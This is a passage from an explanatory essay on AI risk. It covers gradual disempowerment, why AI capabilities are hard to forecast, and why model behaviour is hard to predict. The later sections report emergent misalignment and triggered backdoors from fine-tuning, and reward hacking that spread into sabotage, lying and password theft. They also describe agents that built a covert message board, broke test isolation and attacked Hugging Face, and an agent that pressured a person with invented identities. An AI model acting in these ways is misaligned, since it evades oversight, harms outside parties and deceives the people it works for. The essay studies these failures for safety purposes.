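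The attack is as abrupt as anything in a decisive scenario, but here a healthier world would have recovered. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Her scenario makes a better case for a catastrophic risk than for an existential one, because this connectedness explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

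Even so, her argument weakens the common claim that work on today's harms competes with work on existential risk. If disinformation and insecure devices make a society less able to survive a shock, then reducing them also helps reduce existential risk.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many factors with no single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

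His example begins with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows the building of data centres, so computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies' own researchers and national security agencies can use the best ones. Rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

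Any particular story this long is unlikely to come true. If it needed seven steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of less than 1 per cent. But Barak offers it as one of many possible routes, and a disaster of this general kind could be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. The category is so broad, though, that almost any disaster with several causes would fit it, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his guess.

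### Why these dangers are hard to foresee

A company that automates its accounts, or a minister who asks an AI to draft a bill, has a sensible reason for doing so. Neither decision takes away anyone's influence by itself, and refusing would have an obvious disadvantage. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such decisions, which nobody is responsible for tracking.

Tests of individual models can't measure the gradual loss of human influence. They examine what a particular model can do or tends to do, so an honest, harmless and obedient model would pass, even though it could still replace half a civil service. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems rather than one, and assigns much of the work of managing it to society. The same model might be harmless in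 a country with independent courts and dangerous in one without them, and its developer couldn't tell which by studying the model.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring society instead, by tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. But they admit that there is often no outside standard to compare such figures with. If AI drafted 80 per cent of a country's laws, its legislators might have stopped governing, or they might still be deciding what the laws should do and using AI only to write the text.

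Familiar statistics could even be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple economic model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. One possible explanation for the rise is that people become more valuable in the tasks only they can do, because cheap AI does everything around those tasks. Workers in such an economy would see their pay rise for years and might reasonably conclude that the pessimists had been wrong.

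To the objection that her accumulative model is too complex to predict anything, Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity makes it more realistic, and she hopes computer simulations will help to find the thresholds. She thus defends the model as a description of the world but largely concedes the point about prediction, since nobody can yet say how much distrust or insecurity would be too much.

### Whether people would push back

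In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe people as onlookers. Their accounts describe changes that reinforce one another, but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly, so it might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

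Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it stops working once AI can do their jobs. Consumers, likewise, can boycott a company or pay extra for work done by people only while they have a good share of the money. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early on, when people have the least reason to resist.

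However, people sometimes act before they are harmed. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI is enough to change society and redirect the technology. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, but a prediction of disempowerment might instead provoke the resistance that prevents it. The gradual scenarios leave out this possibility, though Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A government that suppresses an uprising may end up stronger than before, and he accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

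Some people fear a "permanent underclass", in which AI makes human labour worthless and nobody born poor can ever rise. Barak notes that many economists doubt this is plausible, and thinks it couldn't last in a democracy anyway. American voters of both parties share a dislike of AI, he argues, and a government whose voters were suffering would have to respond. Rapid growth would also give it more money to do so.

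This argument is persuasive about poverty in a country that remains a democracy. It doesn't apply to a coup, which removes the voters' power, and Barak himself considers it an open question whether democracy will survive. It also doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because people could be comfortable, vote regularly and still have little effect on decisions that AI systems draft, explain and carry out.

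The claim that lost influence could never be regained is the hardest to assess. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes, however brutal, still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state whose factories, police and army ran without people would not have that weakness, but no existing state is close to this. As long as people maintain the power stations and command the troops, they could take back authority they had handed over, though a country that did so alone might fall behind rivals that did not.

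### Restricting strong models or sharing them

Keeping strong models from the public makes misuse harder, but it gives an advantage to the people who still have access. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to attempt mass murder. A billion users would include about a hundred such people, while a thousand users chosen at random would almost certainly include none. But if the thousand people with access are senior officials and company executives, they are the people best placed to seize power, and nobody else would have a comparable model to resist them with.

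Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution, and thinks neither extreme would end well. He wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. OpenAI's initial restriction of GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of users could meet that standard if it stays temporary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

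Monitoring might make wide access safer. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is thinking of using an American model for an attack. The officer risks little by trying if the model can only refuse, but much more if the attempt might expose the whole plan. To protect ordinary users' privacy, Barak would let only AI monitors read their conversations, under strict rules about what the monitors may report. However, a government that could secretly change those rules could use the monitors to find its critics.

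Wide access also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, and could speed it up by letting more employers and ministries replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as taxing AI revenue, limiting AI ownership of assets and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these to be stopgaps, since each gives up some of the value AI could create, and companies and countries that ignore them would gain an advantage. But the measures are compatible with wide access. For example, a country could block models from helping with dangerous viruses, give its courts and newspapers the best models available, and still require a human judge to decide each case.

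## Why a new model's abilities are hard to predict before training

Before training a large model, engineers can estimate fairly accurately how well it will predict text. They are much worse at estimating whether it will be able to perform particular tasks, such as writing code for a working cyberattack or talking a novice through a laboratory procedure. Companies' safety policies set thresholds based on what models can do, so a company may spend months training a model without knowing which thresholds it will cross.

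### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Researchers fit it to the results of small models and then extrapolate to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. The model's size, p, is its number of weights, and d is the amount of training data. The constant ε is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra error from the model's limited size, and η/d^κ is the extra error from limited data. Researchers choose the values of ε, ζ, η, ι and κ that best match the results from their small models.

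Suppose ι and κ are both 0.3. Doubling both the size and the data multiplies each of the last two terms by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81. It also takes about four times as much computing power, because the network processes twice as much data with twice as many weights. A hundred times the computing power would roughly halve the part of the error above ε.

The constants in a scaling law are hard to estimate. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data, and for some time developers trained language models on too little text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could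 see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

Even a perfect forecast of a new model's loss would be little help in predicting its performance on particular tasks, because the loss is the model's average prediction error over all kinds of text. Suppose one word in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, where a smaller one gave it 10 per cent. The error on those words falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average error falls by only about 0.002, which is too little to notice on a graph of the loss.

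Loss and ability are still closely connected. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But researchers can find out what abilities come with a given loss only by training a model to that loss, and a next-generation system is usually meant to reach a loss that no earlier model has reached.

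### How steady progress can produce a sudden ability

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step makes the whole attempt fail. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task only about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the fiftieth power). Its success rate will be about 8 per cent if per-step reliability is 95 per cent, 61 per cent if it is 99 per cent, and 95 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no change as per-step reliability rose from 90 to 95 per cent, then a jump as it rose from 95 to 99 per cent.

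A forecaster could predict this jump by listing the steps and measuring the model's reliability on each one. Real tasks are harder to predict. If a model always fails one necessary step, its success rate on the whole task stays at zero, however good it is at the others. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes. If a model gets 5 per cent of steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those mistakes, its effective reliability is 99 per cent per step. Learning to check its work would therefore raise its success rate on the task from 8 to 61 per cent, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

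The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on separate hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed one whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Small gains at each step could explain this result, but so could a new ability to plan or to recover from errors.

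### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Their examples included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and modular arithmetic, which works with remainders, like the hours on a clock. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), small models seemed incapable of modular arithmetic, and accuracy began to rise suddenly once training took more than 10^22 calculations. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly as developers scaled up their models.

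Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an illusion caused by how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the right answer has five digits and a model gets credit only if all five are correct. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct fragment of the answer, improve predictably.

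This is encouraging for forecasters, who might see an ability coming if they tracked the right measure. However, many dangers depend on all-or-nothing success. A computer attack that is nearly right, for example, usually doesn't work. Forecasters also have to choose a smooth measure before the ability appears, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs afterwards. Changing the measure doesn't always help, either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

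### How well researchers can predict scores on particular tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably with scale on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The result also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. On a test of common sense, one group's models followed a smooth curve while another group's did not, although the two groups had trained on some of the same collections of text. The proportion would probably be different for other models and tasks, but it shows that a researcher who assumes a smooth curve could often be wrong.

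More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict how a model's accuracy would change as its training continued. It reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a simpler formula that also accounts for how much material the model is given in its prompt, and its predictions held up on models whose training compute differed by a factor of a thousand. These results are useful for planning a product but less reassuring about safety, because the average error can be small even when the error on a safety-critical task is large.

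In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best score, rather than the typical score, that developers could reach with a given amount of computing power. Using thousands of openly available models, they drew a curve for each of six benchmarks so that about 98 per cent of models scored below it. They then checked the curves against models from the following months. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of that target. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve, because developers were getting better results from the same computing power.

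However, Zhang and colleagues compared new models only with earlier ones that used similar computing power. Their result therefore shows that models using the same amount of computing power continued to get roughly the same scores on most benchmarks, which is easier to predict than how models using much more will score. They also say that a new type of training method could raise the attainable scores at every level of computing power.

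### Abilities that people discover after training

A model's first test scores often understate what it can do. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, further training, software tools or more computing time. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already scored close to the best attainable on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Someone who judged a base model by its mathematics scores would badly underestimate what it could do after elicitation.

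People can also improve a finished model's results without changing its weights. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave GPT-6 Astra ten problems. On its own, the model solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, used far more computing time and solved nine for $1,888. How many of these problems GPT-6 Astra can solve therefore depends on how much someone is willing to spend.

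Letting a model write out its reasoning makes an even larger difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any intermediate steps. Without them, leading models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. With written reasoning and tools, models of the same period could often do programming tasks that take an expert many hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but developers who had never tried written reasoning would have had little idea of what their models could do.

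Evaluators try to correct for this problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose suitable software to run it in, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the real test on separate tasks. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Thousands of users can then spend months finding better ways to use the model, which a forecast made before training would also have to anticipate.

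### How forecasts have fared

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to make predictions related to threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions on the first 38 questions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

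| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, since faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. The forecasters' error is therefore better described as one large mistake about the speed of AI than as four separate ones. Treating the results as independent would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'.

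The superforecasters and experts overestimated progress on hydrogen, however. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the algorithm either.

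Extending the trend would have predicted Claude Mythos Preview's abilities less well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen computer security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. An organisation that planned its defences around the trend would have expected attacks of this quality in about November 2026, but they became possible in April.

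Some people at first thought the two models were equally good at hacking, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks were also so easy for both models that the scores could not show which was better. Only newer, harder tests revealed the difference.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. After organisations began using it, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 of them rose in May to 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the project, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Someone who correctly predicted a jump in hacking ability would therefore also have needed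 to predict which part of hacking it would affect.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, although he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. Such a trend helps forecasters only if they know how large the next model will be. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no published training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed models, including all those he selected from 2026. Outsiders therefore lack one of the main numbers needed to use a scaling law.

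The most surprising recent advance was in mathematics. In mid-2025, AI's leading achievement in the field was matching the world's best school pupils. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, later solved dozens of open problems over a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

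Experts in the field had not expected this. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the hundreds of papers OpenAI released on October 6. Tim Santens had thought one result, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite techniques in the model's solutions to two very different problems. These mathematicians know well how hard the problems are, but many of them had no special reason to follow the progress of AI. People who did follow it were also uncertain. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure.

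*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's results on 372 problems. Most of the rest are general proofs. It would have been reasonable to expect mainly counterexamples, since a computer can search through a huge number of cases. The paper also notes that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. Even someone who had predicted that rate could not have used it to identify which problems those would be.

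### Measures that have risen steadily

Some broad measures of ability have risen much more steadily. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that steady doubling fit the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. When models work without writing out their reasoning, their time horizon has also doubled fairly steadily, about once a year since 2019.

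Sudden jumps on single tasks are consistent with this regularity. If a hundred tasks each go from nearly impossible to easy at a different time, the share of tasks a model can do will rise gradually. Averaging makes the total predictable but hides which task will be next. It can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

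The rate of doubling has also changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's more recent data imply a doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, and about fiftyfold if it doubled every 129 days. A forecaster who had the right type of curve but used the old rate would therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly five. AI's growing role in AI research could change the rate again.

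The measure is also becoming less reliable as models improve. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on such tasks illegitimate because of reward hacking. The trend is therefore strong evidence that general ability grew steadily until about early 2026, but weaker evidence about the most capable models since then.

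### Which abilities people can forecast

People can forecast average performance over many tasks reasonably well for a year or so if developers keep using similar methods and spending grows at a familiar rate. They can also forecast a particular ability if models already have part of it and someone has found a way to measure that part. For example, ExploitBench, one of the newer tests in Epoch AI's index, divides a complete attack on a web browser's software into 16 stages and gives credit for each one, so evaluators can track models' progress towards full control before any model achieves it.

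Forecasts are much less reliable when every existing model scores zero and nobody knows which skills are missing. This was true of many open problems in mathematics until this year, and it may be true of designing a new pathogen. A new training method or a new way of using a finished model can also make a trend obsolete. Forecasters can allow for such surprises by giving wider ranges, but they can't say which abilities the surprises will involve. Steady progress on every published benchmark would not reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test.

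## Why a new model's behaviour is hard to predict before training

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's abilities, forecasters would not know how it would tend to behave. They can at least extend benchmark trends to estimate abilities, but they have nothing comparable to a scaling law for whether a model will lie, cheat or attack a system nobody asked it to attack. Two of the main experiments on the subject surprised the people who ran them.

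### Why the same score can hide different behaviour

Different aims can earn the same score in training. Suppose a company trains a model on a million programming tasks and scores each answer by running automatic tests on the code. The result might be a model that solves the problem the user described, or one that does whatever makes the tests pass. If the tests are sound in 99 per cent of the tasks, both models would write the same code and earn the same reward on 990,000 tasks. On the other 10,000, the second model could score by exploiting a faulty test, so training slightly favours it. The company sees only a rising score, but the difference becomes obvious when the model gets a job that the training didn't include, such as one where it can edit the tests.

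There can be more than one kind of model that does whatever scores well. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. This definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Which kind a company gets depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which examples it sees afterwards and how people word the tasks.

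### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained them a little further on a narrow set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the examples were 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security holes. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. According to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, GPT-4o gave troubling answers about 20 per cent of the time on questions unrelated to code. The team called this "emergent misalignment".

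*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect did not appear in two controls, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and what the model learned from the code depended on whether the user would have wanted it to be insecure.

The team also fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a certain trigger. According to The Decoder, those models seemed strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but otherwise normal, so someone testing one without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

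Betley's team found the effect by chance. Before publishing, they described various experimental results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are better evidence than experts' recollections, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. They are still weaker evidence than a forecast, because the researchers didn't have to predict what the models would do.

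Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on medical advice, one on financial advice and one on sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject eight times, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

Training data can make a model misaligned without being harmful itself. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, fine-tuned models on odd but innocent tastes. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on a liking for toilet humour and the like. Another group had found a rate of 4 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. These rates are low, but screening the training data for harmful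 content would not have caught the innocent tastes.

Some of the more dramatic claims about emergent misalignment have less support. Earlier work suggested that the misalignment appears suddenly and that a few good examples can reverse it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized open model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The model became misaligned as expected. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse this, and more bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. They studied only one model, but a developer who trusted the first result would have thought the improvement was permanent, when more bad advice could undo it.

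The usual way of measuring the effect is also crude. Most studies use another AI model to judge the answers, then report a single rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that this rate captures the overall size of the problem reasonably well, but that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. The rate can be low even when one kind of behaviour has changed a lot, and a model that has simply become worse at answering questions can look as if its behaviour has changed. A developer who could predict the rate would therefore still not know which behaviour to guard against.

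### When cheating in training spreads

Companies do not normally train models on sabotaged code, but large training runs do contain faulty tasks, which models find and exploit for reward. This is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

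Telling the model firmly not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely, which fits Betley's result with educational code. If the instructions forbid cheating but it still raises the model's score, training rewards the model for disobeying people. Permitting the cheat lets the model earn the same reward without disobeying anyone. Developers now give such permission during training, a technique called "inoculation prompting". It reduces the harm from cheating they have failed to prevent, though the model still learns to cheat.

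The November study depended on hints that a real training run would not contain. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to Anthropic's normal practice in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They called the model Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic might have produced without its efforts to prevent reward hacking.

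In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. It tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In one test, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons, and it carried out the attack anyway. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

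This is strong evidence that the extra training caused the change, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of cheating, because the earlier version also had less training overall. A better control would be a model given the same amount of training on tasks where cheating was impossible.

The 2025 model went on to sabotage safety tools, but Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no visible grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Its misconduct was extreme but tied to the task, much as Barak's idea of bounded misalignment would suggest. Anthropic trained both models, and both cheated, but the cheating spread in different patterns. Someone using the first study to predict the second would have correctly expected the model to misbehave, but would have misjudged the situations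 in which it did so.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, similar behaviour caused damage outside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents began to communicate anyway.

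The agents' message board began during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in a shared system asking whether other agents had it. Others found such notes and added their own, until the system served as a message board. In early July, the agents' heavy use brought the system down, and staff wiped the board while repairing it. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood the board's significance, and agents built another within days of the tests resuming.

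METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so well under a tenth joined the main board.

Some of the agents' behaviour was ordinary reward hacking on a larger scale, since they were looking for ways to pass tasks they could not solve. Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to get a high score. Agents divided the work among themselves and traded expertise. According to METR, some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for what they called the "collective". One agent had written that it should not harm real systems outside the test. It paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with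 a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission and continued.

Some other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop the participants from moving private data. The agents were often copies of the same model, so knowing the model would not have been enough to predict what a particular agent would do.

Most of the agents had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grader would check *how* they had found it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents found the answer, so they gained nothing by continuing. A forecaster who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the tasks, and assumed that agents do what raises their score, would have predicted that they would stop days earlier.

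OpenAI can now explain much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones no model had solved, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that had been solved before. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join in. The company also believes the habit of communicating spread from training in which it had given agents an official tool for working together.

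OpenAI later reviewed one training run that had contributed to the main model and found signs of trouble there too. Agents had probed the limits of their environment more and more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, so monitoring it alone would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents.

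Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed further cases that summer. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which an agent invented identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

People have drawn opposite lessons from the OpenAI case. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, says that even someone who knew of every mistake would not have foreseen the attack. It concludes that better rewards and security may prevent similar attacks, but developers will still not get exactly what they train for. Others think the incident was mostly a failure of ordinary security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test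 environments.

The security explanation has considerable merit. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents using the board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers. In a test it built afterwards, using its normal product software and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it after learning what had happened.

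But poor security explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they tried. The four incidents Anthropic has found help to separate these two questions. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one the instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

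Anthropic then tested several models in simulations based on elements of these situations. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. All three faced the same security fault, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic searched its training data but could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. It had seen no warning of misconduct this severe in its checks before release.

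Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models attacked real targets. It first said that the models had mistaken the targets for part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task. If a developer with full access to a model can misread its behaviour after the event, a forecast made before training has little chance of getting the details right.

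Someone could also have predicted the OpenAI case, at least in general outline. Researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade. Anthropic had already published a study, apparently in the spring, which found that teams of AI agents produce "more effective but less aligned" solutions than single agents do. After May, it was easy to predict that agents would exchange messages again, because OpenAI's staff had watched them do it.

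The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks is a better example of unforeseeable behaviour. Perhaps somebody could have inferred it from OpenAI's training agents to cooperate, but that inference is very easy to make in hindsight. A fair test would have been to describe the set-up to experts in June, before anyone knew the answer, and ask them what the agents would do.

The events of June 27 support both views. The people who responded could see the message board and did not expect it to lead to an attack on another company. That was a failure of security practice, since a cautious rule would have stopped the test whatever they expected. It was also a failure of prediction by people with much better information than anyone could have had before training. The best practical argument for the security view is that good isolation works without a correct prediction. Isolation will help less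 once companies give the same models internet access and real work.

### What researchers can predict and repair

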